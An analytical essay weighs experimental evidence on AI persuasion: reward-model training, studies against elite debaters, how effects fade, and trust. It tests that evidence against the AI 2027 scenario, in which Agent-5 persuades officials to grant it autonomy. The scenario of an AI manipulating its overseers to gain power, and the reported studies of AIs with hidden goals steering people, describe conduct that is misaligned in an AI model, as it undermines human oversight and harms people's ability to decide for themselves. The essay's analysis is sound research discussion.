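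Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter, now also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that Alexander had mostly talked past them. They had never claimed that biology fixes human ability, which they think depends on tools, including AI. They also said that irreducible error can change, since better polls make elections easier to forecast. They claim that having the most computation isn't a decisive advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all of the accuracy available. This argument is reasonable for forecasting, but they don't offer a similar one for persuasion.

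*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI makes the people almost unbeatable by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves them. Former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for nearly two decades that a human and a computer together would beat the best chess computer alone. According to the critique, the human became useless in such teams around 2013. It lists the prediction about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) partly supports this, but the people in that experiment were strangers, and the paper cautions that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

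The choice of comparison matters a great deal for the race ending, because Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with humans who have AI tools working for them, and the Committee's best tool is Agent-5, the same AI that is trying to persuade it.

### A training signal for persuasion

A high ceiling on persuasion matters little if an AI can't learn to reach it. AIs that write code get a training signal, a measure of success to learn from, whenever they test the code. Some critics say persuasion has no comparable signal, because nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a reply was. They also say that an AI doesn't pick up the skill automatically from its general training.

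Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that a signal of this kind is possible. They trained a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, on 56,283 conversations in which an AI argued about British political issues and participants reported their opinions before and after. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. A small model that could run on a laptop went from moving opinions by about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations had no clear effect, so the measurements of success seem to have mattered more than the good examples.

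The signal was also fairly easy to collect. At about nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take some 8,400 hours, or four years of one person's working time, and thousands of people can have them at once. But the reward model helped the leading companies' models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies were too alike for choosing among them to help much. They also found that larger models were more persuasive when all had the same later training, so some of the skill does come without training aimed at persuasion.

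Clicks on adverts provide a training signal from everyday life. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used them to train a model to write adverts. Meta compared past adverts that were identical except for their text, trained a reward model on which versions got more clicks, and then trained the writing model to score well with it. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good adverts.

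The researchers wanted to train on purchases, but these were too rare, so they used clicks instead. Agent-5 would have the same problem, but much worse. Thousands of people see an advert, whereas a vote to give an AI more autonomy happens only a handful of times, and the voters may take months to decide whether they regret it.

An AI could get around the shortage of people by practising on other AIs. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a persuader by rewarding it when a simulated listener came to agree with it more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive to two others built by different companies, so it hadn't merely learned the first one's quirks. But all three listeners were language models, and may share quirks that people lack. *ToMAP* also found it hard to train on whole conversations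 and had to reward single turns instead. Winning an official's trust takes many conversations, and an early favour may not help until the last one.

### Slow experiments on people

Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a related worry about speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge of society to come slowly too, since it often requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies won't let AI companies expand such experiments quickly.

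The AI Futures Project replied that this assumes AIs will always need more data than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Alexander and his colleagues treat social knowledge as a skill like any other, which an AI could learn quickly if it learned enough from each example. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day when they wrote, and they asked how efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from those conversations.

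Most of those conversations contain no record of whether anyone was persuaded. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax bill rarely comes back to report how they voted, and even a very efficient learner can't learn from a result that was never recorded. But there are so many conversations that a small fraction might be enough. If one in 10,000 showed whether a person had changed their mind, 300 million conversations a day would supply 30,000 examples, and two days would yield more than Hackenburg and colleagues used. A company could also vary its chatbot's arguments and compare the results, if its users and regulators tolerated it. This much feedback could plausibly make an AI very good at changing ordinary users' opinions.

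A reader of AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter was then called, pointed out that people change their behaviour when they feel thwarted, so the persuader has to deal with a target that keeps changing. The reader links this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop running, which no program can solve for every possible program. That limit doesn't prevent good predictions in most cases, and a persuader can adapt as well. But lessons from past conversations go out of date once people learn to recognise a technique, and politicians have more practice at this than most people.

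Driving may also be too easy a comparison, because nobody masters the US Senate in twenty hours. Johnson came to Washington as a congressman's aide in 1931 and became majority leader in 1955, about 23 years later. An AI that learned politics 100 times as fast as he did from its own dealings with people would need nearly three months. Agent-5 wins over the Committee in the same month OpenBrain starts using it, so it would already need most of its political skill by then, from books, records of other conversations and whatever Agent-4 had learned about the company.

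## What experiments and surveys show about AI persuasion

Ordinary commercial AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, at least in typed conversation, so Agent-5 wouldn't have to start from nothing. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford University and the London School of Economics. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AIs and humans held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

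### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The conversation typically took 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in agreement beyond that group's. The researchers told the persuading AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to rely on facts and evidence.

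Study 1 set the AIs against random online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

For Study 2, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Study 3 included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000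 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

In the first two studies, the AIs produced an average shift of 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best of the 275 people who competed with them.

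In Study 4, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pp of the bonus. The lead was 10.8 pp in the paper's first version, the figure Clark reported in issue 462 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*.

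### More claims, delivered faster

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AIs wrote 294 words in under a second. In another part of Study 2, the researchers held the AIs to roughly the debaters' speed and length, and the AIs' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero.

The researchers infer that AI is more persuasive than humans because it delivers more information. The limit cut the AIs' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers detected no clear difference between AI and human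 persuaders. The claims didn't have to be true, and people who heard more false ones were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

The experiment can't separate the effects of speed and length, because the limit changed both. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random, so it may partly reflect something else, such as how well a persuader knew the subject. But the explanation fits earlier results. In the 2025 experiments that also produced the persuasion reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best.

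The same advantage that beat the debaters would help Agent-5 in its written reports to the Committee. But Agent-5 also talks to officials over video. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas a lobbyist speaking at 150 words a minute is more than four times as fast, and Agent-5 can't talk much faster than that and still be understood. A human lobbyist in the room would therefore recover much of what the debaters lost by typing, although Agent-5 would still have more facts ready.

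The result also gives little support to the idea that AIs persuade by understanding each listener, since at human speed the AIs only tied with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving an AI information about a participant's opinions and background made it just 0.43 percentage points more persuasive. Agent-5 might gain more from tailoring, because it could learn much more from years of someone's email than these systems could from a few survey answers.

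### Whether larger models persuade better

Models become more persuasive as they get larger, but only slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models and estimated that ten times as much computation in training adds 1.59 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add less than five points. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

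They also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information they had tried. It would shift the average participant by 15.9 percentage points and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, while getting nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

Newer models have since surpassed every system in these experiments, and extrapolating from chatbots may be a poor way to predict what a superintelligence could do. Still, nothing in the data resembles the jump from slightly better than a champion debater to 4.0 in politics.

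### From a shift to a changed mind

On a scale where 50 is neutral, the AIs' average shift of 13.9 points converts only opponents who started within 14 points of the middle. Someone who starts at 40 ends up at about 54, a lukewarm supporter, but someone who starts at 20 ends up at about 34, still firmly opposed.

Even so, 48% of initial opponents became supporters after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Many of them must have started close to the middle or moved much further than average. A few would probably have switched without any persuasion, since people seldom give the same answer twice. The figure is still impressive, and that rate would help a persuader who needs one more vote on a committee of ten. But the participants were mostly judging policies they had no part in making. The AIs' lead was 5.4 pp among people who knew more about the issue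 and 7.0 pp among those who knew less.

Voters choosing between candidates moved less. In experiments around the 2024 American election, a six-minute chat shifted support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Nature Asia notes that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard.

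Most of the effect wears off. When the Oxford-led team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The person who went from 40 to 53 would be back at about 42. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. More of the effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the shift among American voters remained some weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat was intended to make Democrats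 feel warmer towards Republicans, but only a faint effect remained after a week.

The fading of persuasive effects matters much less to the race ending than to an election campaign, because an official who talks to Agent-5 every day never goes ten months without hearing from it.

### From opinions to actions

Agent-5 needs people to do things, such as voting to give it more autonomy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

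The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were different from those that collected the most petition signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The AIs changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support a petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already did.

This fits the plot of AI 2027 better than a large shift in opinion would, because the Committee is already sympathetic and only has to act. It would help Agent-5 less with the investigators in Congress. A signature is also a small commitment. It takes a minute, the signer gives up almost nothing, and no opponent is waiting to use it against them.

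### Trust over repeated conversations

These experiments mostly measure how much a stranger can persuade someone in 15 minutes. Deference takes longer to build, and few researchers have followed the same people through repeated conversations with an AI.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%.

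Trust started high rather than building up gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped AI advisers more than human advisers. An AI that had been right about the first four questions could still persuade people to accept a wrong answer on the fifth.

Officials are in a similar position to the experiment's participants, since they can check Agent-5's advice on power plants but not its account of its own goals. The experiment gives some reason to think they would keep trusting it about both, although five short conversations about physics and probability differ greatly from advising a cabinet secretary.

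In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after consulting ChatGPT, another person or no one. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups gave similar amounts: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

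This may be because the AI wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it usually endorsed whatever the person already had in mind, and when it suggested a figure, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. An AI with an agenda could use the same trust to push people toward its own choice, though it might lose some of that trust by disagreeing with them.

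Nobody has tested months of daily advice. *Talk2AI* (2026), which offers one of the few datasets on repeated persuasion, followed 770 Italians through four rounds of conversation. In a quiz experiment with older models, AI's edge over human persuaders shrank over repeated rounds, which hints that familiarity could work against it. The participants in all these studies were also on their own, whereas an official has staff who check claims, colleagues who want something else, and rivals eager to expose a mistake.

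DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) imitated a rival's warning in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before the chatbot tried to correct their views on economics. The strongest warning made people argue back more and reduced the AI's effect by 28%. Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained, which is discouraging for the few people in AI 2027 who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. But a single message from a researcher is milder than the attacks an AI would face in Washington, where opponents would repeat the warning every day.

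### Have Narayanan and Kapoor been refuted?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest. The main experimental evidence against it in *AI is Not Normal Technology* is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In that study, an AI with personal information about its opponents was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. The newer experiments are stronger evidence of the same kind, because the humans in them were experts.

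None of this tests the prediction. People give up nothing when they change their opinion about a tax. Giving 21 pence to Save the Children does cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily.

Shopping experiments come a little closer to showing that AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of participants chose products that a chatbot was promoting, even after the researchers had warned them about the promotion. However, they valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without a sales pitch valued theirs, so it is hard to say that they acted against their own interest.

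In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), over 40% of participants treated an AI as an authority on what they themselves would do. This made them more likely to give up a guaranteed reward, which reduced their earnings by 11–43%. But the AI didn't argue for anything. Participants only had to believe it could predict their choices, so the experiment is more about deference than persuasion.

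A decisive test would be hard to run ethically. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for Google DeepMind. They used small bonuses and invented products because they couldn't justify causing real harm. Compared with information cards, an AI with a hidden goal was very effective at steering people's investments, less effective on public policy and least effective on health supplements. When told to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt, the AI used them more than three times as often, but usually had no more success.

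The critique also mentions suicides linked to chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These cases are disturbing, but they involve very few of the people who use chatbots, and it is hard to know what each person would have done without one. They also don't show how chatbots compare with a skilled human manipulator.

The prediction stands for now, but the argument behind it, that humans are already close to the limit, looks weaker. The best-prepared humans changed opinions in text by less than 10 points and the AIs by nearly 14, so humans are clearly not at the limit on that task. Anyone who still expects a human-level limit on persuading people against their interest needs a reason why that task should be different. One possible reason is that people check claims more carefully when they have something to lose.

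### Trust outside the laboratory

Some users are already strongly attached to particular chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. But the protests only delayed its removal. OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. AI 2027 predicts that officials will feel much the same about losing Agent-5, and their objections would be harder to ignore because they would be the ones deciding whether to keep it.

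Evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and critics attacked him for it. The Pentagon has sought access to Anthropic's leading model for all lawful purposes. These reports show that governments want to use AI, but not how often officials follow its advice against their own judgement.

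MIT Sloan describes professionals who questioned an AI's answers as they might question a junior colleague's. The AI defended its original conclusion with more data, complimented them on their assessment and talked about what "we" had found. Officials who check Agent-5's work by questioning it would be relying on a method that can fail even when the AI has no plan to deceive them.

The American public remains wary of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys the following month and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five. Politicians who rely on AI may also lose support. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning reduced support for politicians who use AI to research policy.

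Yet people use AI even though they say they distrust it. Jones and colleagues note that by 2025 more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT. Americans have long disapproved of Congress while re-electing their own representatives, and they may likewise fear the AI industry but trust the chatbot on their phone. That kind of trust would be enough for the events of late 2027, when Agent-5 needs a few hundred officials to keep consulting it. The change in public opinion by mid-2028 would require a bigger shift from today's views.
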